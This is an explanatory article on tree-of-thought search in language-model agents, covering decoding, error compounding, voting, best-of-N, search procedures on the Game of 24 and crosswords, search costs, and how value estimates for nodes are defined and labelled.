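# Tree-of-Thought search in language-model agents: value estimates, stopping thresholds and search budgets

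## Background: language models, agents and search trees

Tree-of-thought search is a family of methods for solving multi-step problems with a language model. A program asks the model for several possible next steps, scores the resulting partial solutions, extends the promising ones and abandons the rest. It repeats this until a solution is good enough or the computation budget runs out. The name comes from Tree of Thoughts, a method introduced in 2023, but the idea of searching a tree of partial solutions dates from the 1950s. Search is attractive for language models because they write in one pass, from left to right, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

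### How a language model writes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, as *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) sets out, with each token conditional on all the earlier ones:

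p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The program can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 these become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

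The right temperature depends on how many answers the model will generate. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used a temperature of zero when the model had one guess per problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred, because a hundred nearly identical answers are little more useful than a single answer.

### Why an early mistake matters

Cobbe and colleagues also stated that models of this kind "have no mechanism to correct their own errors", the weakness that search is meant to repair. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing repairs an error, then a chain of t steps is right with probability pᵗ. With a 1% error rate per token, about 37% of 100-token chains would be right, a figure that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites in order to dispute it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha,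 Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the number of steps and find that the longest task a model completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%.

Neither assumption holds, and they err in opposite directions. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay*, grammar and context nearly determine most tokens and the risk is concentrated in a few key ones, so counting every token makes long answers look far more error-prone than they are. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They had models keep a running sum using a dictionary that mapped words to integers, and supplied the plan so that only execution could fail. The more wrong answers they inserted into the record of earlier turns, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this affected larger models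 too.

Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that newer models still had it when the error was in the chain of reasoning itself. They sampled 64 chains per question on competition mathematics and checked what answer the model would give after its first step alone. When that early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average.

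Hard questions could account for part of this correlation, although the gap persisted when the researchers grouped questions by difficulty. In a second experiment, they introduced errors themselves by changing the answer in a correct write-up by 1 or 10 and feeding the write-up back as the first step. One model's accuracy was 28.5% with the altered write-up and 94.8% with the original; the other's was 37.0% and 71.4%. A nearly complete solution with a wrong number in it is a harsher test than an ordinary slip, and both models were small (7 and 8 billion parameters). The two papers are still compatible, because the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues inspected did not refer back to their earlier answers at all, whereas a model continuing a chain has to build on what is already there.

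### Chains of thought, votes and best-of-N

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such chains by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when prompted for the answer alone. When the prompt included worked examples, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

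The extra text does not help merely by giving the model more tokens to compute with. When the researchers had the model write dots instead of reasoning steps, or write the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all. At the time, the method helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, but that limit no longer applies.

A single chain of thought sampled from a model may reach a wrong answer by chance. Self-consistency, or majority voting, therefore samples several chains for the same question, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems released by Cobbe and colleagues. Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the problems with one greedy chain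 and 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled chains.

Voting relies on wrong chains reaching different answers. If a model is right 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote as long as no single wrong answer reaches 30%. If one wrong answer appears in 40% of the chains, voting lowers accuracy. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers better than essays. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the chain, adjusted for length. This did not improve accuracy (74.1%) because the model assigned similar probabilities to correct and incorrect chains.

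Best-of-N replaces the vote with a score. The model independently produces N complete answers to a problem x, a scoring function r rates each one, and the program returns the answer yᵢ with the highest r(x, yᵢ). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives this definition. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100 and scored the answers with a verifier, a second language model that they trained to predict whether a solution reaches the correct answer.

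Sampling more answers makes it more likely that at least one is correct, but a person or program still has to pick it out. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists diverse candidates and a reliable selector as the two conditions for best-of-N to improve results. The selector can be the weaker part. With the smaller of the 2021 verifiers, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then fell, which the researchers attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rated highly.

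### Agents

A model that only writes text cannot look anything up or run a program. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request, such as a search query or a command. A surrounding program carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes the same loop, recommends a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, and warns that errors can compound.

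An early form of this loop is ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the results. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave PaLM-540B three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. On a fact-checking test, the agent scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for a plain chain of thought. On questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, it did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%.

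The researchers read 200 of the attempts on those questions to see why. Invented facts explained 56% of the plain chain's failures and none of the agent's. Of the agent's failures, 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful, after which it struggled to recover. It also sometimes repeated the same reasoning and action over and over. An agent of this kind follows one path. It can try something else after a bad result, but it keeps no record of untried alternatives to go back to.

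### Search trees

A search tree is such a record. One small puzzle is to get from 2 to 13 in exactly three steps, where each step either adds 3 or doubles the number.

```
2
├── +3 → 5
│        ├── +3 → 8   → 11 or 16
│        └── ×2 → 10  → 13 or 20
└── ×2 → 4
         ├── +3 → 7   → 10 or 14
         └── ×2 → 8   → 11 or 16
```

Each position in the tree is a node, and the starting point is the root. A node consists of the problem and the steps taken so far, so 8 appears twice at the same level, once for each partial plan that leads to it. A branch joins a node to one that follows from it. The depth of a node is its number of steps from the root, and the branching factor, here 2, is the number of next steps each node offers. Expanding a node means creating the nodes that follow from it, and the frontier is the set of nodes that the program has created but not yet expanded. Backtracking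 means giving up on one path and resuming from an earlier node.

Search methods differ in how they choose which frontier nodes to expand. Breadth-first search expands every node at one depth before it goes deeper. Depth-first search follows one path to its end and then backtracks to the most recent untried alternative. Beam search goes level by level but keeps only a fixed number of the best-scored nodes at each depth. Best-first search expands the best-scored node on the frontier, at any depth.

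The last two methods need a score. A natural score for the puzzle is the distance between the current number and the target, where smaller is better. The table gives the number of expansions each method needs for targets of 13 and 14. Each method tries addition before doubling and checks each new number as it appears.

| Method | Target 13 | Target 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 5 | 6 |
| Depth-first | 4 | 6 |
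| Beam, keeping one node | 3 | never finds it |
| Best-first | 3 | 7 |

When the target is 13, the score favours the right nodes, and the two methods that use it are the fastest. When the target is 14, the score is misleading and works worse than no score, because the route runs through 4 and 7, which score worse than their neighbours. Beam search drops 4 at the first step and cannot recover it (a beam that keeps two nodes drops 7 one step later). Best-first search expands all seven nodes that can be expanded before it reaches 14.

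Reasoning in language fits the same scheme. Li (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search*, treats a state as the problem followed by every thought so far. A thought is a piece of text that forms one step, such as an equation or a paragraph of a plan. Each step appends a thought to the state, and for an agent it also appends the tool's reply. The search tree is larger here because the possible next thoughts are practically endless. The program therefore has the model propose only a handful, but even five proposals per node over eight steps make 390,625 complete paths. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, conclude that methods without a score scale poorly to such spaces, and that accurate scores for open-ended reasoning remain hard to design.

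Tree search involves three decisions: which node to extend, which output to return, and when to stop. In the puzzle, only the first is difficult, because it is easy to check whether a result equals 13. There is no such check for a travel plan or a legal argument, so the scores have to guide all three decisions.

In the mid-1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in logic and used rules of thumb to avoid trying every possibility. Game-playing programs learned from experience how to evaluate positions, starting with Arthur Samuel's checkers player in the same decade. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that scored board positions.

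### Reasoning models

Language models can now correct some of their own errors, so the 2021 claim that they cannot is out of date. Developers train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In it, they try an approach, check it and sometimes abandon it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to train such a model. The company applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to tasks such as mathematics and code where a program can check the result. As training went on, the model reflected on its own steps and explored alternatives more often, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

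Researchers disagree about how much of this the training created. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model already produced such reflections before any reinforcement learning, and that they were more frequent in the trained model but not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives theoretical support for a larger role for the reward. It proves, for an idealised setting, that a model trained only to imitate the shortest correct solutions learns no backtracking strategy, whereas a model rewarded for correct outcomes and penalised for length does learn one. This is plausible in practice too, since the shortest solutions contain no wrong turns to backtrack from.

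Retreats are common in these chains. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found an average of about 24 per chain in a small model, whose chains averaged roughly 7,100 tokens. Further reinforcement learning left both averages almost unchanged, but failed attempts contained fewer retreats than before (27.7, down from 31.4) and successful ones were longer.

Such a chain does much of what a search tree does, without a separate program to track the frontier. However, an abandoned attempt stays in the chain's text, where it can influence what follows, while a program that runs a tree can resume from an earlier node with the failed branch removed. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier history reduced the harm from past errors in models without a thinking mode. But the tree needs a score for every node, and the program cuts off whatever the score undervalues.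 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counted extra computation at the time of use among the main sources of recent progress in AI. Ways to use that computation include a tree run from outside the model, a longer chain, and more independent chains with a vote or a scorer at the end.

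## How a tree of partial plans grows

Shunyu Yao and his colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts in May 2023. The method needs no training, because a program gives an ordinary language model a different prompt for each job. To apply it to a new problem, a developer has to choose the size of a thought, a way to generate thoughts, a way to evaluate nodes, and a search algorithm.

### The parts of the method

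A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several good and varied ones, unlike a whole book, and large enough for the model to judge whether it is likely to lead to a solution, unlike a single token. In the original experiments, a thought was one equation in an arithmetic puzzle, one word in a crossword, or a short plan for a piece of writing.

The generator is the call that produces next steps. For long thoughts, such as paragraphs, the program can draw independent samples by running the same prompt several times, because two samples rarely coincide. Short thoughts would often come out identical, so the program instead asks for a list of different next steps in a single call. The model's earlier suggestions are then in its context, so it can avoid repeating them.

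The evaluator is usually the same model with a different prompt, but it can also be a model trained to estimate values. It can score each node separately, with a number or a label, or it can compare several nodes in one prompt and vote for the most promising. With voting, a node's score is the number of votes it receives over repeated calls. Voting suits qualities that are hard to rate in isolation, such as the coherence of a passage. But a vote only ranks the nodes that were in the same prompt, so a search that compares scores with a fixed threshold must score each node separately.

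### Two search procedures

The developers called their first procedure breadth-first search, but it is a beam search that keeps b nodes at each depth. It starts from the bare problem and repeats four steps at every level:

1. The generator proposes next steps for each node kept so far.
2. The program appends each proposal to its parent node, which creates the new candidates.
3. The evaluator scores every candidate.
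4. The program keeps the b candidates with the highest scores and discards the others for good.

After a set number of levels, the model writes an answer from the best remaining node.

The second procedure is depth-first search with a pruning threshold. The generator proposes next steps for the current node, and the program tries them in order. If a candidate scores above the threshold, the program moves to it and generates again from there. If not, the program drops the candidate and all its possible descendants, then tries the next one. When a node has no candidates left, the program backtracks to its parent. It records an answer whenever it reaches full depth, and can then stop or continue until the budget runs out.

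Beam search always fills its b places, even if every candidate is poor. A threshold can let all of them through or none.

### The Game of 24, level by level

In the Game of 24, a player makes 24 from four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. Each thought is one equation that replaces two of the numbers with their result, so a complete game takes three equations.

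The evaluator receives the numbers that are left and labels them "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether they can still make 24. The program asks for three evaluations of each candidate and adds them up. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a walkthrough with code, reproduces the official prompts, in which the middle label is "likely", and gives the weights:

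score = 20 × (number of "sure") + 1 × (number of "maybe") + 0.001 × (number of "impossible")

The walkthrough calls these weights ad hoc. They rank a node with one "sure" label above a node with three "maybe" labels, but the resulting score is not a probability of success.

Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. The official prompts include this game as a worked example, so the proposals and labels below are invented to illustrate the procedure. The arithmetic is real. At the first level, the generator proposes eight equations:

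| Proposal | Numbers left | Three evaluations | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure, maybe, sure | 41 | yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | yes |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2.001 | yes |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | maybe, impossible, impossible | 1.002 | no |
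| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |

Only the first three nodes can reach 24. The evaluator failed to identify the fourth and fifth as dead ends, but their only effect here is to take up two places.

At the second level, the generator extends all five nodes. Three of the resulting candidates leave 4 and 6: 13 − 9 = 4 from 6, 9 and 13; 10 − 4 = 6 from 4, 4 and 10; and 9 − 3 = 6 from 3, 4 and 9. With two numbers left, the evaluator can try every operation, and it labels these three candidates "sure". Every other candidate is a dead end, but the program still keeps five nodes, so it fills the last two places with candidates that score 0.003.

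At the third level, 4 × 6 = 24 completes the three good branches. A final call turns the equations into one expression, such as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24 or 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) = 24.

Real labels vary more than these. Hugging Face's walkthrough also includes depth-first runs with GPT-4 on the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8, with a pruning threshold of 3. In one run, the first proposal was 1 + 1 = 2, which leaves 1, 2 and 8. These can make 24, since (1 + 2) × 8 = 24, but the node scored 2.001, so the program pruned it. The sixth proposal was the same equation with the remaining numbers in a different order. That node scored 21.001, and the search went on to solve the game. The same position had scored 22 in an earlier run.

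That earlier run failed instead because its search was deliberately limited to two candidates per node. The program reached 3 and 8, tried 3 + 8 and 8 − 3, and backtracked without trying 3 × 8.

### How many calls a game takes

The first level of the example takes one proposal call and 24 evaluations. If the five nodes at the second level yield six candidates each, that level takes five proposal calls and 90 evaluations. With two numbers left, each node has about four candidates, so the third level takes five proposal calls and 60 evaluations. The model has then produced 185 outputs, not counting the final expression.

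Hugging Face's breadth-first run on the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 8 was similar. It used 16 proposal calls, including those for the final answer, and produced 69 candidates. The model evaluated each candidate three times, and these 207 evaluations made up 93% of its outputs. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) assume about 70 nodes per game and four model runs per node, and put the method's cost at about 100 times that of a single answer.

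### Results on the Game of 24

The original experiment tested GPT-4 on 100 games, numbers 901 to 1,000 in a collection of 1,362 ordered from easy to hard for people. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, chosen by an oracle | 33% |
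| Best of 100 chains, chosen by an oracle | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one node per level | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five nodes per level | 74% |

The oracle is a perfect judge that counts a game as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right. Most tasks have no such judge, but here a few lines of code can check an expression. Repeated sampling could therefore achieve the 49% in practice, and it is the fairest comparison for the tree's 74%.

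About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation. In the example above, opening with 4 + 9 = 13 makes the game impossible to win. Tree search drops such an opening after one level and uses its remaining calls on others.

The tree generated about 5,500 tokens per game and cost $0.74, while a hundred chains generated about 6,700 tokens and cost $0.47. The tree cost more because of its prompts. GPT-4's price was then $0.06 per thousand generated tokens and $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens, so the generated text accounts for $0.33 and the remaining $0.41 would pay for about 13,700 prompt tokens. The total is about 19,200 tokens per game, and *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives the same figure for the method. Most of the text the model processed was therefore instructions and worked examples that the program resent with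 each call.

For $0.74, a developer could have sampled roughly 160 chains instead of 100. The extra 60 would probably have narrowed the 25-percentage-point gap a little, but are unlikely to have closed it.

### Results on writing and crosswords

In the creative writing task, GPT-4 received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. The tree had two levels. GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted five times for the best one, then wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. This is close to running best-of-N twice, first on plans and then on passages.

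GPT-4 also graded the coherence of the results from 1 to 10. The average was 6.19 for direct answers, 6.93 for a chain of thought and 7.56 for the tree. Some of the researchers compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found 38 similar. Each passage cost $0.32 with the tree and $0.07 with a chain.

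This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic results, since the same model wrote, selected and graded the passages. A simpler method, having GPT-4 revise its direct answers repeatedly, raised their average score from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's. Revising the tree's passages raised their average to 7.91.

The third task was a set of 20 five-by-five crosswords, each with ten clues. The tree could be up to ten words deep, and the developers used depth-first search with a limit of 100 steps. At each node, the program worked out which letters were already fixed for the remaining clues. It then prompted the model five times for words to fill in next, with a confidence level for each, and combined the replies into a ranked list. The evaluator checked whether each remaining clue could still have an answer. If it judged any clue impossible, the program pruned the node.

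The developers then removed pruning and backtracking in turn:

| Method | Letters correct | Words correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 40.6% | 15.6% | 1% |
| Tree with depth-first search | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| The same without pruning | 65.4% | 41.5% | 5% |
| The same without backtracking | 54.6% | 20% | 5% |

Backtracking mattered most. Without it, the program kept filling in the most promising word and could overwrite earlier ones, and it got only slightly more words right than chain-of-thought prompting. The share of correct words is a better measure than the share of puzzles solved, because with 20 puzzles, the difference between solving 20% and 5% is only three puzzles.

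Pruning helped on average but sometimes removed the solution, because GPT-4 mistook some of the rare and obsolete words in crosswords for errors. Without pruning, the search found the full solution to four puzzles, three of which the pruned search could not solve within 100 steps. However, it chose the correct solution as its final answer for only one of the four.

Tree search helped much less on ordinary questions. In a smaller test, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. A chain of thought already solved most of these, which left few early mistakes for a search to correct.

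### The division of labour

Each call in the search has one job. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023), which includes the Game of 24 among its applications, names the two main ones the thought proposer and the state evaluator. The coordinator is ordinary code that extracts the remaining numbers from each proposal, adds up the labels, sorts the nodes and decides which to keep.

The workers do not share a conversation. In the official prompts for the Game of 24, each one receives only a small part of the search:

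| Worker | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The numbers left and one worked example | The original numbers and earlier equations |
| Evaluator | The numbers left and eight worked examples | The equations behind them and the rival candidates |
| Answer writer | The original numbers, one branch's equations and five worked examples | The other branches |
| Answer checker | The original numbers, the final expression and six worked examples | The equations |

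Such narrow prompts are short and keep failed branches from influencing new ones, but a worker that gets an unsuitable input has no other context to use. Near the end of Hugging Face's breadth-first run, the proposer received only the number 6, from which no further step is possible. It replied with steps such as 8 + 6 = 14, taking the 8 and 14 from its worked example. The code caught this error because it scores any node zero if the node should contain a final answer and does not.

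The evaluator made a similar mistake. Three nodes in that run had only the number 6 left, yet three of their nine evaluations gave the label "sure". A program could have compared 6 with 24 with negligible computation, so developers should use code for any check it can do.

The order of the calls determines how long a search takes. In a beam search, the proposals for all the nodes at one level can run at the same time, and then all the evaluations can. The program needs every score before it can choose the best five nodes and start the next level. Hugging Face's run has four levels with two rounds each, so its 223 outputs could finish in eight rounds. A vote can't start until all the candidates it compares are ready. Depth-first search allows less parallel work because each move depends on the previous score.

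The split also adds overhead. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) counts communication between workers as part of the overhead of planning, along with tokens, delays and tool calls. It treats how much to check and coordinate before an action as a decision the agent has to make.

Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, dropped separate workers. Their prompt contains worked examples of an entire search, including dead ends and returns to earlier nodes, and the model writes out its own search in one or two calls. They report better results than tree search on the tasks they tested, with far fewer tokens. They argue that a model proposes better candidates when it writes them in sequence. For example, when a model listed prime numbers, its second most likely choice for the first item was 1, which is not a prime, but the list it wrote in sequence was correct.

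But one of their own experiments supports using separate contexts. They gave a model simple sums such as 11 − 2, preceded by correct equations that all had the same result, such as 15 − 5 = 10 and 8 + 2 = 10. The more equations the prompt contained, the less often the model got the new sum right. A search in a single context similarly accumulates earlier results. Reasoning models now search within one chain without needing such examples.

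### Which worker matters most

Because the workers are separate, a developer can use a different model for each job. The creators of Tree of Thoughts tried this on the Game of 24 with GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5:

| Proposer | Evaluator | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 19% |

Replacing the evaluator lowered the score by 10 points, while replacing the proposer lowered it by 43. This makes sense for a game with few winning moves, since the evaluator can only select from the steps the proposer generates.

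Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, repeated the test with open models of about 2, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They averaged over all the answers to a game, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those above. With a 70B proposer, the tree succeeded 33.4% of the time with an 8B evaluator and 33.8% with a 70B one. With an 8B proposer and a 70B evaluator, it succeeded 1.9% of the time, slightly less than the 2.3% the 8B model achieved by answering directly, without search.

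To separate proposing from evaluating more cleanly, the researchers replaced either the proposer or the evaluator with a program that had the solutions and made errors at a fixed rate. When the program proposed steps, the models tested as evaluators performed almost identically on the Game of 24. When the program evaluated steps, larger models were clearly better proposers, and the gap widened as the evaluation became more accurate. Proposing was hard for all the models. At each of the first two steps, fewer than a quarter of the candidates were distinct and could still lead to 24.

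Chen and colleagues recommend pairing a large proposer with a small evaluator, which saves a good deal of money because most of the calls are evaluations. But the evaluator can be too small. With the 2B model as evaluator, the 70B proposer's success rate fell to 10.8%, about the same as its 10.4% with a plain chain of thought.

The advantage of the tree also depended on the puzzle. The researchers tried Knights and Knaves, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out which. With three characters, the tree raised the 70B model's success rate from 40.4% with a chain of thought to 52.0%, a much smaller relative gain than in the Game of 24. Each character has only two options, so a single chain is more likely to choose correctly.

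### Growing a thinner tree

Five nodes per level is a rule of thumb, and much of the tree may be unnecessary. Azarmehr and colleagues asked what shape the best tree would have. In their model, a program can resume generation from any node it has already created, and each generation leads to a random next node. They define OPT(x) as the expected number of generations needed to reach the solution from node x under the best strategy.

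If the program knows OPT exactly, its best strategy is to keep generating from its current node until it gets a new node with a lower OPT, then move there and repeat. It never needs to return to an earlier node. The resulting tree is a single path with dead ends hanging off it, which the researchers call a caterpillar.

Even this limited backtracking can save a lot of work. Suppose a solution takes n steps, and each generated step is right half the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. A program that can retry each step needs 2n generations on average, or 20 for a ten-step solution. Without retries, a complete attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten steps, so the number of independent attempts needed grows exponentially with n. The advantage depends on recognising a wrong step as soon as it appears.

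In practice, the program has only the evaluator's estimate of OPT, and a strict caterpillar could get stuck at a bad node. Azarmehr and colleagues therefore tested a looser version, which picks the node to expand at random from all nodes created so far, strongly favouring those with good scores, and stops as soon as it finds a solution. They used GPT-4 on the same 100 games as in 2023, with two runs per game and up to 15 expansions per run. At least one of the two runs succeeded in 81% of the games, using an average of 15,300 tokens. The original tree had solved 74% using 19,200 tokens.

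A gap of seven games in a hundred could be due to chance, but using about 20% fewer tokens is useful in itself. The search may be slower, though, because each expansion depends on the scores from the one before. Its 15 expansions could take up to 30 rounds of calls, compared with about eight for the beam search.

The method also did better on the 20 crosswords when both searches were limited to 20 steps. It got 50.0% of the words right and solved three puzzles, while the original tree search got 39.5% and solved one. With its full 100 steps, the original search got 60% of the words right.

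These gains came from changing the coordinator's rule, while the same model still did the proposing and scoring. Another possible saving is to discard nodes that add nothing new. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) applies an idea from classical planning, in which a search drops a state unless it contains a fact, or a small combination of facts, that has not appeared before. In the Game of 24, the best-known test of tree search, an exact calculation showed that an average of 88.2% of states could be discarded, and no game required combinations of more than three facts. This is only a potential saving, because a language model would have to recognise the redundant states itself.

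## Value estimates: what they measure and how they are learned

A value estimate is the probability of eventual success if the model continues from a node. A program can therefore use it to compare nodes at different depths or in different problems, and to decide whether a plan is good enough to stop searching. By contrast, the scores in the Game of 24 search, such as 60 or 2.001, rank nodes but have no unit.

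### The value of a node

A policy is a rule for choosing the next step. Here it is usually a language model with a given prompt and temperature. The value of a node s under a policy π is

V(s) = P(success | s, π)

The value of a state s is the share of attempts that would succeed if the policy were run from s many times. For tasks with partial credit, the value is the expected final score instead.

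The same node has different values under different policies. Suppose 4 and 6 are left in the Game of 24. A competent player multiplies them, so the node's value under that player's policy is 1. A policy that picks one of the four operations at random succeeds a quarter of the time, so its value is 0.25. One step earlier, the numbers might have been 4, 4 and 10. That node has eight distinct next steps if we always subtract the smaller number from the larger and divide the larger by the smaller. Only 10 − 4 = 6 keeps the game winnable, so the random policy's value there is 1/8 × 1/4, or about 0.03, while the competent player's is still 1.

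This calculation follows a general rule. The value of a node is the average value of its next steps, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each one:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) × Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the chance of success after taking step a from s. Adding a thought has only one possible result, so Q(s, a) is the value of the new node. A tool call can return different results, so Q(s, a) averages over them.

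### Correctness, confidence, progress and cost

A correct step can still make a problem unsolvable. If the goal is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is valid arithmetic, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, so the resulting node has a value of zero under every policy.

How often a step is logically correct but doesn't contribute to the right answer depends on the task. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) compares two ways of labelling steps, one by whether they are logically correct and the other by whether they are correct and also contribute to the right answer. The two labels agreed 98.6% of the time on GSM8K, but only 56.9% on the Game of 24.

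The researchers then trained a model on each kind of label and used it to guide a beam search. On the Game of 24, the model trained on correctness alone did not guide the search towards solutions, but the other model did. On GSM8K, the choice of label made little difference. In the final round, 65.9% of the paths were right with the correctness-only model and 67.4% with the other.

An incorrect step can also be nearly harmless. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then returns with the back button. The term "process reward model" covers both models that score correctness and models that estimate value, so a developer who adopts one should find out which labels it was trained on.

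A model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own text, is a poor substitute for value. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models attempt tasks from four agent benchmarks eight times each. Choosing the attempt with the highest average confidence gave success rates of 29.0% and 51.5%, whereas choosing at random would have given 33.1% and 54.7%. In one customer-service task, an agent correctly refused to cancel a booking, but its tool calls had low probabilities. The researchers attribute this to tool calls being rarer than ordinary prose.

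Progress is the change in value that a step brings. In reinforcement learning it is called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For the random policy, moving from 4, 4 and 10 to 4 and 6 is progress of about 0.22. Progress helps identify which step in a long attempt most affected the outcome. It is less suitable for choosing between nodes in different parts of a tree, because a step that raises the value from 0.05 to 0.25 shows more progress than one that lowers it from 0.80 to 0.78, but leads to a much worse node. Some methods combine value and progress. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes one that adds a step's estimated value to the improvement since the previous step, as measured with a second policy. BAVT, a method covered under search budgets, also scores progress.

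Finally, a node's value does not reflect how many more calls are needed to finish. If success is worth 1 and each further call subtracts 0.01, a node with a value of 0.60 that needs 40 more calls has a utility of 0.20, while a node with a value of 0.50 that needs five more has a utility of 0.45.

### Where the labels come from

To train a value model, a developer runs a policy on many problems and saves the partial solutions as nodes. Each node then needs a label. *QLASS* (2025), a paper on step values for agents, describes how researchers moved from human labels to automatic ones.

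#### Outcomes and rollouts

The label that takes the least compute to produce is the outcome of the attempt that the node came from. Every node in an attempt gets a 1 if the attempt succeeded and a 0 if it failed. These labels are right on average but very noisy. If a node's true value is 0.375, each label is off by 0.375 or 0.625.

Rollouts reduce the noise. The developer has a model complete the solution N times from the same node and counts the k completions that succeed:

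label = k / N, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the node's true value, which k / N estimates. Three successes in eight completions give a label of 0.375 with a standard error of about 0.17. A neighbouring node with five successes in eight gets 0.625, but the difference of 0.25 is about the size of its standard error, so the second node may not be better. Reducing the standard error of a label to 0.05 would take about 94 completions per node.

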